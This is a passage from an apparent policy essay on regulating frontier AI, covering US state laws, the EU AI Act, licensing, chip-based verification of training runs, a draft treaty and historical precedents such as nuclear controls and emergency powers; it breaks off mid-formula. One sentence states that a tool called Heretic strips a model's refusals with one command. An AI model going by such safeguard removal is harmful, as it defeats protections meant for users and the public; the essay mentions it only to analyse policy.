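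Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can't exceed $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue. The public can't demand to see incident reports, although the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature an anonymised summary every year from 2027. This secrecy may protect a company's security, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the office is doing its job.

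New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the Act requires the same plans and release reports as California's law and defines catastrophic risk the same way. But developers get only 72 hours to report an incident, and they can face a $3 million penalty for each repeat violation.

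New York also goes further by requiring large developers to register. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement of who owns the company and whom officials can contact. The developer must also pay a share of the costs of the regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services. The filing requirement is closer to registering a company than to getting a drug approved, because the bill doesn't let the regulator reject a statement over the model's dangers. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, but only after notice and a hearing. The regulator may consider adding reporting requirements without a new vote by legislators.

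Illinois passed the third such law in July 2026. It goes beyond the other two by making large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028. In the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied. This could expose a company that ignores its own plan, but the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the plan is good. The developer may also redact the audit report before giving it to the state.

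Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because frontier developers operate in all three states. Levi and colleagues call them an "emerging patchwork". The first description seems more accurate because the main duties are so similar, although companies face different deadlines and paperwork.

These requirements do little about threat actors. The leading open models for which Epoch AI has estimates were trained with roughly a twentieth of the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The laws also don't cover someone who fine-tunes another developer's frontier model, unless their own training passes the threshold. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

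The laws also leave out most of what a government might do with AI, so they offer little protection to people who fear the state more than companies. All three exclude lawful activity by the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and New York's definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental bodies.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Its developer must notify the European Commission but may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of business users.

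The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce its dangers, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, whereas SB 53 contains no power to stop a release. Companies can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts. The rules have no expiry date, but the Commission must review them periodically.

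Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties if their weights, architecture and instructions for use are public and their licence lets people use, change and share them freely. Models that pose systemic risk are not exempt. Leading open models trained with 4 to 6 × 10^24 operations fall just below the threshold for systemic risk. Testing an open model before release matters much more than the Commission's power to withdraw it, since copies would remain in use.

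The voluntary *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI helped write, recommends setting the warning levels in tests more conservatively for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can't add controls after release. This is almost the opposite of an exemption. It makes sense for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't justify burdening every small open model.

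The AI Act also restricts some government uses of AI. It bans social scoring and limits live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions, but it doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption covers some of the uses that people worried about tyranny fear most.

### Checks on customers and exports

A developer that doesn't own enough chips can rent them from a cloud company. In January 2024 the American Commerce Department proposed making these companies verify their foreign customers' identities, including names, addresses and means of payment. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department would have set the technical threshold for such models.

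These checks affect more people than the disclosure laws do, because a cloud company has to ask every customer for some information to find out which ones are foreign. Banks already run similar checks to prevent money laundering. A cloud company could run its checks without reading customers' data, since it knows how many chips each one rents and for how long. But a malicious customer could evade them by using a front company, splitting a job among several providers, or renting from a country without such a rule. The checks also don't cover people who run open models at home.

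The Commerce Department's Diffusion Rule of January 2025, described in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, would have extended export controls to model weights. It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations and exempted open ones. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the department exempted open models because it judged that the benefits of publishing their weights "currently outweigh the risks", wording that allowed for a different decision later. In May 2025 the department told its officials not to enforce the rule and began to withdraw it.

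### Licences

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper, starts by proposing safety standards, along with registration and reporting requirements so that regulators can see what companies are building. The standards include assessing a model's risks before release, letting outside experts examine it, and monitoring it after release. The paper suggests enforcing them by giving a regulator the power to penalise companies, or by requiring a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps to train one. It gives 10^26 operations in training as one possible threshold for regulating a model.

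Licensing requires a company to persuade an official before it acts, instead of explaining itself afterwards. Of the measures described so far, only licensing would routinely stop a dangerous model before release. It also gives the official much more influence over the company, because a refusal or a long delay could ruin the business. The paper acknowledges that companies might capture their regulator, but leaves most details of appeals and time limits to legislators.

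On the figures used earlier, a licence requirement with a threshold of 10^26 operations would affect only developers who can use roughly a hundred thousand chips for a month. For almost everyone else, the only effect would be that some models might arrive later or never. A university that wanted to fine-tune a published model would need a licence only if the law also covered modification.

### How chips could reveal a training run

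All these rules depend on knowing who is training which AI systems. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yo Shavit proposed a way to get this information from the chips used for training. He wanted to detect large training runs that break agreed rules without exposing developers' data or restricting people's personal computers.

First, software built into each data-centre chip would occasionally record a *hash* of the weights in its memory. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the weights. Even a tiny change to the weights produces a different hash. An inspector could collect hashes without learning the weights, because nobody can work backwards from a hash to the weights.

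Second, the developer would keep a record of the run, including the data, the code and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. When an inspector found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to show which run had produced it. To check that the record was genuine, a computer that both sides trusted could start from one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training and compare the result with the next copy. It could also check the record against a rule, such as a limit on total computation. If the computer reported only whether the run had passed, the inspector would never see the private data.

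The inspector could repeat a random sample of stretches instead of the whole run. If a developer had faked a tenth of the stretches, repeating 30 at random would catch at least one fake about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). For a run of 10,000 stretches, this would take 0.3 per cent of the original computation.

The inspector could also check a random sample of chips rather than all of them. If a secret run used 1,000 of 100,000 chips, and each of those chips kept a record of it, inspecting 300 chips at random would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used. If the run used only 10 chips, the inspector would have to examine about 26,000 for the same chance. The method works much better for frontier training than for small runs, so inspections would become more intrusive as a cap on compute was lowered.

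Third, governments would track chips from the factory to their owners, since an inspector can't sample chips that nobody has declared. Only a few companies make advanced chips, which makes new chips easier to track but helps less with those already sold.

Checking what a chip has computed is technically difficult. The chip's owner can tamper with it, so its software has to be secure against someone who physically holds it. Repeating a calculation on different hardware can give slightly different results, so the check has to allow small discrepancies, and a cheat may be able to hide something within them. Cryptographic proofs can show that a calculation was done correctly without repeating it or revealing the data, but for large models, producing them takes far more computation than the training itself.

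Inspectors would also find it harder to distinguish training from ordinary use than they would have in 2023. Much of training now consists of having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, so the chips spend a lot of time generating answers, as they do when serving customers. thedavidsj's doubt that any technical method can single out dangerous uses is strongest for this problem. Measuring the size of a declared training run is a more limited aim and seems more achievable.

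*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concludes that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to check compliance with rules for projects that use thousands of high-end chips. One method relies on security features in the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If the methods are independent, a cheating state would have to defeat several at once. But many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined cheat, and the paper says the system would need protections against abuse and concentrated power. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, also list how to monitor known chips among their unanswered research questions. Verification is therefore plausible for large data centres, but no government could rely on it today.

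### A treaty to stop the most dangerous training

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing AI systems considered safe.

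The cap is one hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, and the leading open models already exceed it. The treaty would therefore stop several companies from training another model as large as those they have already published.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a registered, monitored facility. At the chip speed used earlier, an unregistered group of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the cap of 10^24. It could pass the 10^22 threshold in 18 days, though, and inspectors might not know unless the owner reported it. Sixty such groups working together could reach the cap in a month, so inspectors would also have to look for owners who were pooling their chips.

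The treaty would cap computation and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Controlling more efficient training methods would keep the cap effective for longer. But a new method may be a few pages of mathematics, which a researcher can write on an ordinary laptop. Somebody would have to decide which ideas were too dangerous to study, and those decisions could affect people who had never trained a large model.

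An international body would verify compliance. The United States and China would be watching each other, so neither could easily use the inspections for its own purposes without the other objecting. Smaller countries would be less well protected if the two agreed. The restrictions would last until AI development could continue safely, which Barnett and Scher think might take decades. Under the draft, ending the restrictions would depend on a judgement about safety, so officials who liked the powers would have a reason to keep judging that development wasn't yet safe.

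Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now. But they acknowledge that better training methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't exist.

### Whether publishing weights is free speech

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what any such law can do. Courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, which blocks speech before it is published. Requiring a licence to publish a model's weights would be a prior restraint if weights count as speech.

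The usual precedent comes from encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student, wanted to publish an encryption program online, but the government told him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026), a federal judge ruled that code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel found the restrictions unconstitutional. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government loosened the rules, and the case ended without a final appellate ruling.

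*The Open Weight Paradox* overstates the precedent when it claims that courts have "consistently held" code to be protected expression. According to SAN, code counts as speech only in narrow circumstances. Even then, the government may be able to restrict it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

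An article in Lawfare argues that weights have a weaker free-speech claim than Bernstein's program because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights function only as instructions for a machine. EFF, an American digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls, thinks restrictions on language models threaten expression because people need access to such tools. These arguments partly address different questions, since restricting a tool can restrict speech even if the tool itself expresses nothing, as licensing every printing press would. The strength of a free-speech claim may therefore depend less on what weights are than on how much a rule prevents people from saying. Vagle considered the question unsettled in October 2026.

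The legal scholar Salib points out that if a model's outputs are protected speech, safety laws that restrict what it may answer will face the courts' most demanding review. The government would have to show that a restriction serves a compelling purpose and is no broader than necessary. A law against detailed help with a biological weapon might survive that review, but a ban on "harmful" answers probably wouldn't.

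Limits on research would be the hardest to defend, because a scientific article is plainly speech. The United States classifies some nuclear research, but the government must meet a very high standard before it can stop a private person from publishing. The draft treaty's research ban would probably need major changes before an American court accepted it.

Disclosure laws have the best prospects in court. In March 2026 a federal judge refused xAI's request to block a different California law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), the judge thought the summaries gave customers useful information for choosing between products. The ruling was preliminary, and its reasoning may not cover everything in SB 53, since a company's opinion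 about catastrophic risk is less like a factual product label than a summary of training data is.

### Limits on the regulator

The simplest protection is a court that can overrule the regulator. California's Attorney General has to sue to obtain a penalty, and New York has to give a company a hearing before fining it for failing to file. A licensing law needs further protections, because an official can do serious harm just by delaying a decision. Open models trail the frontier by a few months, so a new model could be out of date by the time a slow regulator approved it.

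In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court required a state that licensed films to decide quickly, to go to court itself if it wanted to ban one, and to ensure a prompt judicial decision. A law could apply the same rules to the release of AI model weights, whether or not weights count as speech. The regulator would have a stronger case for delay than a film censor, because nobody can undo the release of weights. That justifies a short automatic delay for models that fail a dangerous-capability test, but hardly an indefinite one.

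A *sunset clause* makes a law lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it. None of the three state laws has one for its AI duties. They rely on yearly reports instead, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. An expiry date matters more for a power to stop training or switch off chips than for a duty to publish reports. With an expiry date, a government that wanted to use such a power indefinitely would have to keep winning votes to renew it.

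Dividing authority can also help prevent abuse. One office could inspect chips, another could decide on licences, and a court could hear appeals, so that no single official could both watch a company and punish it. An inspector who received only hashes and test results would have less information to misuse. But decisions take longer when authority is divided, and an emergency could require one within hours. The law could let one official impose a delay of a few days and require a court's approval for anything longer.

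The disclosure, audit and licensing rules apply directly to only a few developers. Cloud checks affect people who rent computing power, most of whom would only have to identify themselves. Shavit's system would not cover home computers. The draft treaty would not cover ordinary computers either, but it would affect small companies, universities and researchers. People who rely on open-weight models could lose access to future ones under licensing rules or a treaty, even if they never deal with a regulator.

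| Measure | Who is watched | Main requirement or ban | Who decides | Appeal, expiry and outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish a risk plan and follow it; report incidents within 15 days | Attorney General sues | Court sets penalty; no expiry; yearly reports to legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Similar, with reports within 72 hours; file a statement before operating | Financial services office; Attorney General sues | Hearing or court; no expiry; yearly reports from 2028 |
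| Illinois's SB 315 | Same thresholds | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Emergency management agency; Attorney General sues | Hearing or court; no expiry; independent auditor |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; strictest duties above 10^25 | Document and test models; Commission can order withdrawal | European Commission | EU courts; no expiry; periodic review |
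| American cloud proposal (2024) | Foreign cloud customers, though all must show whether they are foreign | Verify identity; report some large training runs | Commerce Department | Ordinary court review; no expiry date for the checks |
| Licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* | Frontier developers, perhaps above 10^26 | No release, or perhaps no training, without permission | A licensing authority | Mostly left to legislators; outside experts examine models |
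| Shavit's chip monitoring | Owners of many data-centre chips | Account for large training runs | Inspectors, under whatever rules governments agree | Depends on the law or treaty that uses it |
| MIRI team's draft treaty | Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents; AI researchers | No training above 10^24; limits on research | International body and member states | Rival states watch each other; lasts until development is judged safe |

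## The record of earlier controls and emergency powers

Governments have tried before to keep dangerous technologies from spreading, and several of those attempts are old enough to judge. Some worked better than almost anyone expected, and others failed within a few years. The loss of liberty varied just as much, and it wasn't always greatest where prevention worked best.

### Nuclear weapons

Efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons have slowed it but not stopped it. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory.

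It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so his figures were a warning more than a careful forecast. Many countries that could have built a bomb had other reasons not to. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret work on nuclear weapons.

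Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have fairly modest powers. A country that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material. Inspectors check the accounts, take samples, seal containers and leave cameras running. They try to detect the loss of as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them, partly at a site they had been visiting. About 140 countries have since accepted stricter rules, under which inspectors can visit undeclared places at a day's notice and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

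Inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can't arrest anyone or close a plant. If they find a country cheating, they report it, and other governments decide what to do. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

Prevention worked as well as it did mainly because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making useful amounts of either takes reactors or enrichment plants that are expensive and difficult to hide. Training a frontier model is similar in that it requires huge numbers of chips that only a few companies can make. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hasn't shrunk much. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms, and a country's first bomb would still need several kilograms today. If the requirement had kept shrinking, as in Toner's thought experiment, and at the sixfold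 yearly rate estimated for the compute AI needs, it would have dropped from 6 kilograms to 1 gram in under five years. A stolen bomb also can't be copied for free the way a stolen model can.

Most people never encounter nuclear inspectors. Contrasting uranium with AI chips, thedavidsj argues that controlling the fuel doesn't require watching everyone who uses the electricity. Nuclear secrecy has threatened liberty more than inspections have. In 1979 an American judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its writer had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

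The worst harm came from enforcement between states. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, partly because they wrongly believed it had weapons programmes. The war killed well over a hundred thousand people. A treaty to halt dangerous AI training would face the same problem if one country suspected another of hiding a data centre, and evidence about what chips are computing would probably be harder to interpret than traces of enriched uranium.

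### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

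The ban therefore failed to stop one of the two states with the most resources to break it. It may still have discouraged others, since almost no government now claims a right to such weapons, but a programme that nobody has exposed would look the same as compliance.

Inspecting for biological weapons would have been harder than inspecting for nuclear weapons in any case. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a small amount of starting material can multiply. Negotiators worked on an inspection system until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, saying that it would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. AI chips are also hard to inspect because they have many civilian uses.

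Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that wanted to bring about an apocalypse, was much closer to the actor most people fear in this debate. Its members included trained scientists, and it had hundreds of millions of dollars. It tried to make botulinum toxin, but nobody is known to have fallen ill from it. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but it had used a harmless vaccine strain, and neighbours mainly complained about the smell. The group then turned to the nerve agent sarin, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

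Aum's biological weapons efforts failed not because of the treaty but because growing and spreading a dangerous organism takes practical skill, which money did not quickly provide. AI could weaken that barrier if it became good at teaching the skill. The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear sign of this, but its participants were novices, unlike Aum's staff. Modifying an AI model presents no comparable barrier, because a program like Heretic can remove the model's refusals with one command.

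Japan's response to Aum's 1995 attack was restrained. Police had been reluctant to investigate the group before then because it was a registered religion. A court stripped Aum of its legal status after the attack, but in 1997 an official commission refused to ban the group outright under an older law against subversion. A 1999 law lets the authorities keep groups that have committed mass murder under surveillance and inspect their premises, but they have to seek renewal every few years. So a government can respond to an attack that used weapons of mass destruction by watching a few hundred or a few thousand people instead of everyone.

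The American response to the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, shows how such an investigation can still go wrong. New rules required background checks for people who work with listed pathogens, a burden that fell on few people. But investigators publicly pursued a scientist, Steven Hatfill, who had nothing to do with the letters, and the government later settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million. The FBI eventually concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, who worked in an army biodefence laboratory and died before trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of the few people the country trusted to handle anthrax.

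### Encryption

The American export rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged in the 1990s also applied to software companies. They could easily export encryption programs only if the secret keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about a trillion, so a powerful computer could try them all. Netscape therefore offered a web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to foreigners. In 1995 a French student broke a message from the weaker version in eight days, using computers at the institutions where he worked. Searching for a 128-bit key the same way would have taken 2^88 times as long, far longer than the age of the universe.

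The controls couldn't keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without charging him. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so supporters later published the code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages back into computers.

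In 1993, the U.S. government proposed the Clipper chip for domestic use. The chip would encrypt telephone calls, but police with legal authority could decrypt them by combining two halves of a key. To prevent abuse, two government agencies would each hold one half. Companies were free not to use the chip, and few wanted it. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls American officials could decrypt.

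The design also had a flaw. Each call carried a block of data that identified the chip to the police, protected by a 16-bit checksum. The computer scientist Matt Blaze showed in 1994 that a user could find a random block that passed the check after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make encrypted calls that the police couldn't unlock. The government had given up on Clipper by 1996 and lifted most of the export limits in 2000. The campaign against strong encryption never produced an outright ban, according to a 2026 commentary for the Atlantic Council.

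The controls did have some effect. Most people use whatever their software provides, so many foreigners had weak protection for years. This made them more vulnerable to criminals as well as to American intelligence, even after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using old "export-grade" keys, which programmers had never removed.

The commentary concludes that governments should regulate conduct instead of code. That is reasonable for encryption, which a good programmer can write from a published description and which protects far more people than it endangers. It also works fairly well for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because free copying defeats a ban on either. It works much less well for an unreleased frontier model. Training one can take a hundred thousand chips, so officials could control it by watching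 the few companies that have that many. They never had that option with PGP, which took no such hardware to write.

### Heritable gene editing

A person born from a gene-edited embryo can pass the changes on to their children. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to edit embryos to produce a baby until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines had forbidden this since 2003 but carried no serious penalty.

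In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He had used a forged ethics approval, and several foreign scientists knew something of his plans but did not stop him. A third child was born the next year. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

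So the norm failed, and enforcement came too late for three children. But nobody is known to have repeated the experiment, and the loss of liberty has been small, falling mainly on scientists and the few parents who might want the procedure. Enforcement has worked since then because the people who can do this work belong to a small profession and need hospitals, licences and colleagues. Scientists who want recognition also have to disclose what they have done. There was little money in the work either, though that could change, since an American start-up reportedly raised about $30 million in 2025 to study embryo editing.

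Large AI companies are also exposed to professional pressure, since their staff are known and they want customers. A professional norm might restrain them, though they stand to gain far more from breaking it than He Jiankui did. A fraudster with a downloaded model doesn't depend on a profession's approval. One breach of the gene-editing norm directly harmed at most a few people, so there was still time to enforce the norm afterwards. If a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, punishing its developer a year later would be of little use.

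### How one surveillance power grew

The bulk collection of American phone records shows how a preventive power can spread from suspects to everyone else. It began in the weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks, on the president's authority alone. In 2006 the National Security Agency persuaded a secret court to approve it under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covers records "relevant" to an investigation. The agency received the phone numbers, time and length of nearly every call, but not what people said.

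Analysts could search the records only by starting from a number they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. They could then look at everyone who had been in contact with that number, everyone in contact with those people, and one step further. If each person has 100 contacts and none overlap, the third step alone takes in a million people. In 2009 the court learned that the agency had been breaking even these rules by checking incoming records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard.

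In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reviewed the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records under section 215 of the Patriot Act. It found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. At most, the programme had helped to identify one unknown suspect, who wasn't planning an attack. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that section 215 had never authorised the collection. Congress ended it that year and left the records with phone companies. Under the narrower programme that replaced it, the agency still received more than 500 million records in 2017 from orders covering about 40 targets. The agency later abandoned that programme too, and section 215 expired in 2020.

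This history shows a limit of sunset clauses. Section 215 had an expiry date from the beginning, but Congress renewed it several times while most of the public and many legislators didn't know how officials were interpreting it. The deadline became useful only after Edward Snowden's leak in 2013, when it forced Congress to vote on a programme that everyone could now discuss. An expiry date on a power to inspect chips would likewise offer little protection if the inspectors' working rules were secret.

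The American phone records programme is one case, and Japan's surveillance of Aum's successors has stayed much narrower. The American programme grew partly because copying one more record took almost no extra work. A register of cloud customers would be easier to expand than a programme of data centre inspections for the same reason, since each new inspection takes people and time and asking another customer for a name does not. The phone records programme was also reversed, though that took about 14 years, a leak, and courts and legislators who were free to object.

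### States of emergency and democratic decline

A serious AI disaster would probably lead some governments to declare a state of emergency, which temporarily lets the executive bypass ordinary limits on its power. Political scientists have studied enough emergencies to look for patterns.

In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) describes the method of an earlier version of the study in more detail. The researchers measured democracy using the V-Dem Institute's data, which are based on the judgements of more than 3,000 experts and included 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. They combined these data with two records of declared emergencies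 and adjusted for differences such as economic development and inequality.

Even if an emergency raises the yearly risk of democratic decline by 75 per cent, decline can remain unlikely in any given year. If a democracy had a 2 per cent chance of starting to erode each year, to use an invented baseline, an emergency would raise that chance to 3.5 per cent. The risk builds up the longer the emergency lasts, and over ten years the total chance would be about 30 per cent, compared with 18 per cent without an emergency.

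The earlier estimate was 59 per cent, from the same number of countries over the same years. A change of that size between two versions of one study suggests the result depends noticeably on how the researchers set up the analysis, though the direction was the same in both versions.

It is harder to tell whether emergencies cause democratic decline. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), the earlier version, compared emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make the patient worse. A president who already wants to silence the opposition may declare an emergency for that purpose. A violent uprising might both prompt the emergency and damage democracy directly. Adjusting for income and inequality doesn't remove either possibility. The experts who rate countries also know about the emergencies, and may mark a country down partly because its government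 has declared one.

After a failed coup in Turkey in 2016, President Erdoğan's government used emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs, according to Good Authority. But the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of five countries describes how Erdoğan's party had already been tightening its control of the courts and media for years. The emergency seems to have sped up a decline already under way. The study can't show how risky emergencies are in general, because it covers only five countries, all of whose democracies had declined. The institute acknowledges that many other democracies have come through emergencies without breaking down.

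Changes in democracy also vary with the reason for the emergency. Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024), in *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, studied 170 countries from 1960 to 2019 and compared each country with itself over time. Emergencies declared over armed conflict or mass protest were associated with declines in democracy, while those declared over terrorist attacks showed no effect. Emergencies declared over natural disasters were associated with an improvement of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, which seems too large to attribute to the declaration itself. The paper mentions the results for conflict, protest and terrorism only in passing and does not give the figures.

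Beacham and Hafner-Burton (2024) disagree about natural disasters. In *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, they studied nearly 100 democracies from the 1970s to 2021 and report that repeated disasters make democratic decline 1.5 times more likely, mainly through emergency measures that are difficult to reverse, and especially where the state is weak. The findings may conflict because Rydén and colleagues also included dictatorships, which have more room to improve. Another possible reason is that Beacham and Hafner-Burton looked at repeated disasters, which may wear down a government that could cope with one.

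Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, studied established democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found democratic decline after emergencies over man-made events inside the country, but none linked to natural disasters. An AI-assisted attack would belong in the first group. Peltz also found that abuse was less likely where a country had an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government. This supports having courts and legislators oversee an AI regulator, though countries with strong courts probably differ in other ways that could also explain the result.

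Covid-19 put many governments under similar pressure at once. Emergency powers caused widespread abuses, but many governments gave up the worst of them while the pandemic was still going on. In July 2020, the V-Dem Institute's *An Update on Pandemic Backsliding* reported that most democracies had committed only minor violations of democratic standards or none. By June 2021, according to a later V-Dem brief, 35 democracies had committed moderate or major violations in at least one quarter. Across all the countries V-Dem followed, the number with major violations fell from 37 in the second quarter of 2020 to 19 a year later.

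Written limits on emergency powers don't reliably prevent abuse. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations of emergency and judged 115 of them, or 13 per cent, unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found the opposite during the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies and the risk was higher where the rule of law was stronger.

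A government can act unlawfully only if the law forbids something, which helps explain that last result. In the earlier study, governments that needed a second chamber of parliament to approve an emergency also committed more violations, perhaps because they had one more rule to break. But during the pandemic there was more unlawful behaviour under constitutions that granted broader emergency powers, so giving governments more legal room didn't keep them within the law. Counting unlawful acts is a poor way to compare how much liberty people lost, because a dictator whose constitution allows everything could take it all away without breaking the law.

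### Facial recognition in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether AI itself helps a government stay in control, using data on facial recognition in China. None of the emergency studies tests this. The paper uses 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, and nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of these contracts, 28,023 were between police or other security bodies and companies that make facial recognition.

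Unrest led local governments to buy the technology. When a prefecture (a unit roughly between a province and a county) had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its security agencies signed about 0.2 standard deviations more contracts in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how far values typically fall from their average.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might cause both unrest and purchases. So Beraja and colleagues also used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but has no obvious direct connection with police contracts. They had a program choose the combinations of weather that best predicted local unrest on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Purchases rose even more after unrest predicted this way, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. This is much better evidence of cause than a simple correlation, provided that the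 weather doesn't affect purchases by some other route. The researchers controlled for two of the most likely routes, local income and government revenue.

Testing whether the technology reduced unrest was harder, because the places that bought it were already prone to unrest. Comparing places with and without facial recognition might make it look as if the cameras caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets had less effect where the police already had more of the technology. In their basic estimate, the effect of such weather was

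0.92 − 0.23 × A

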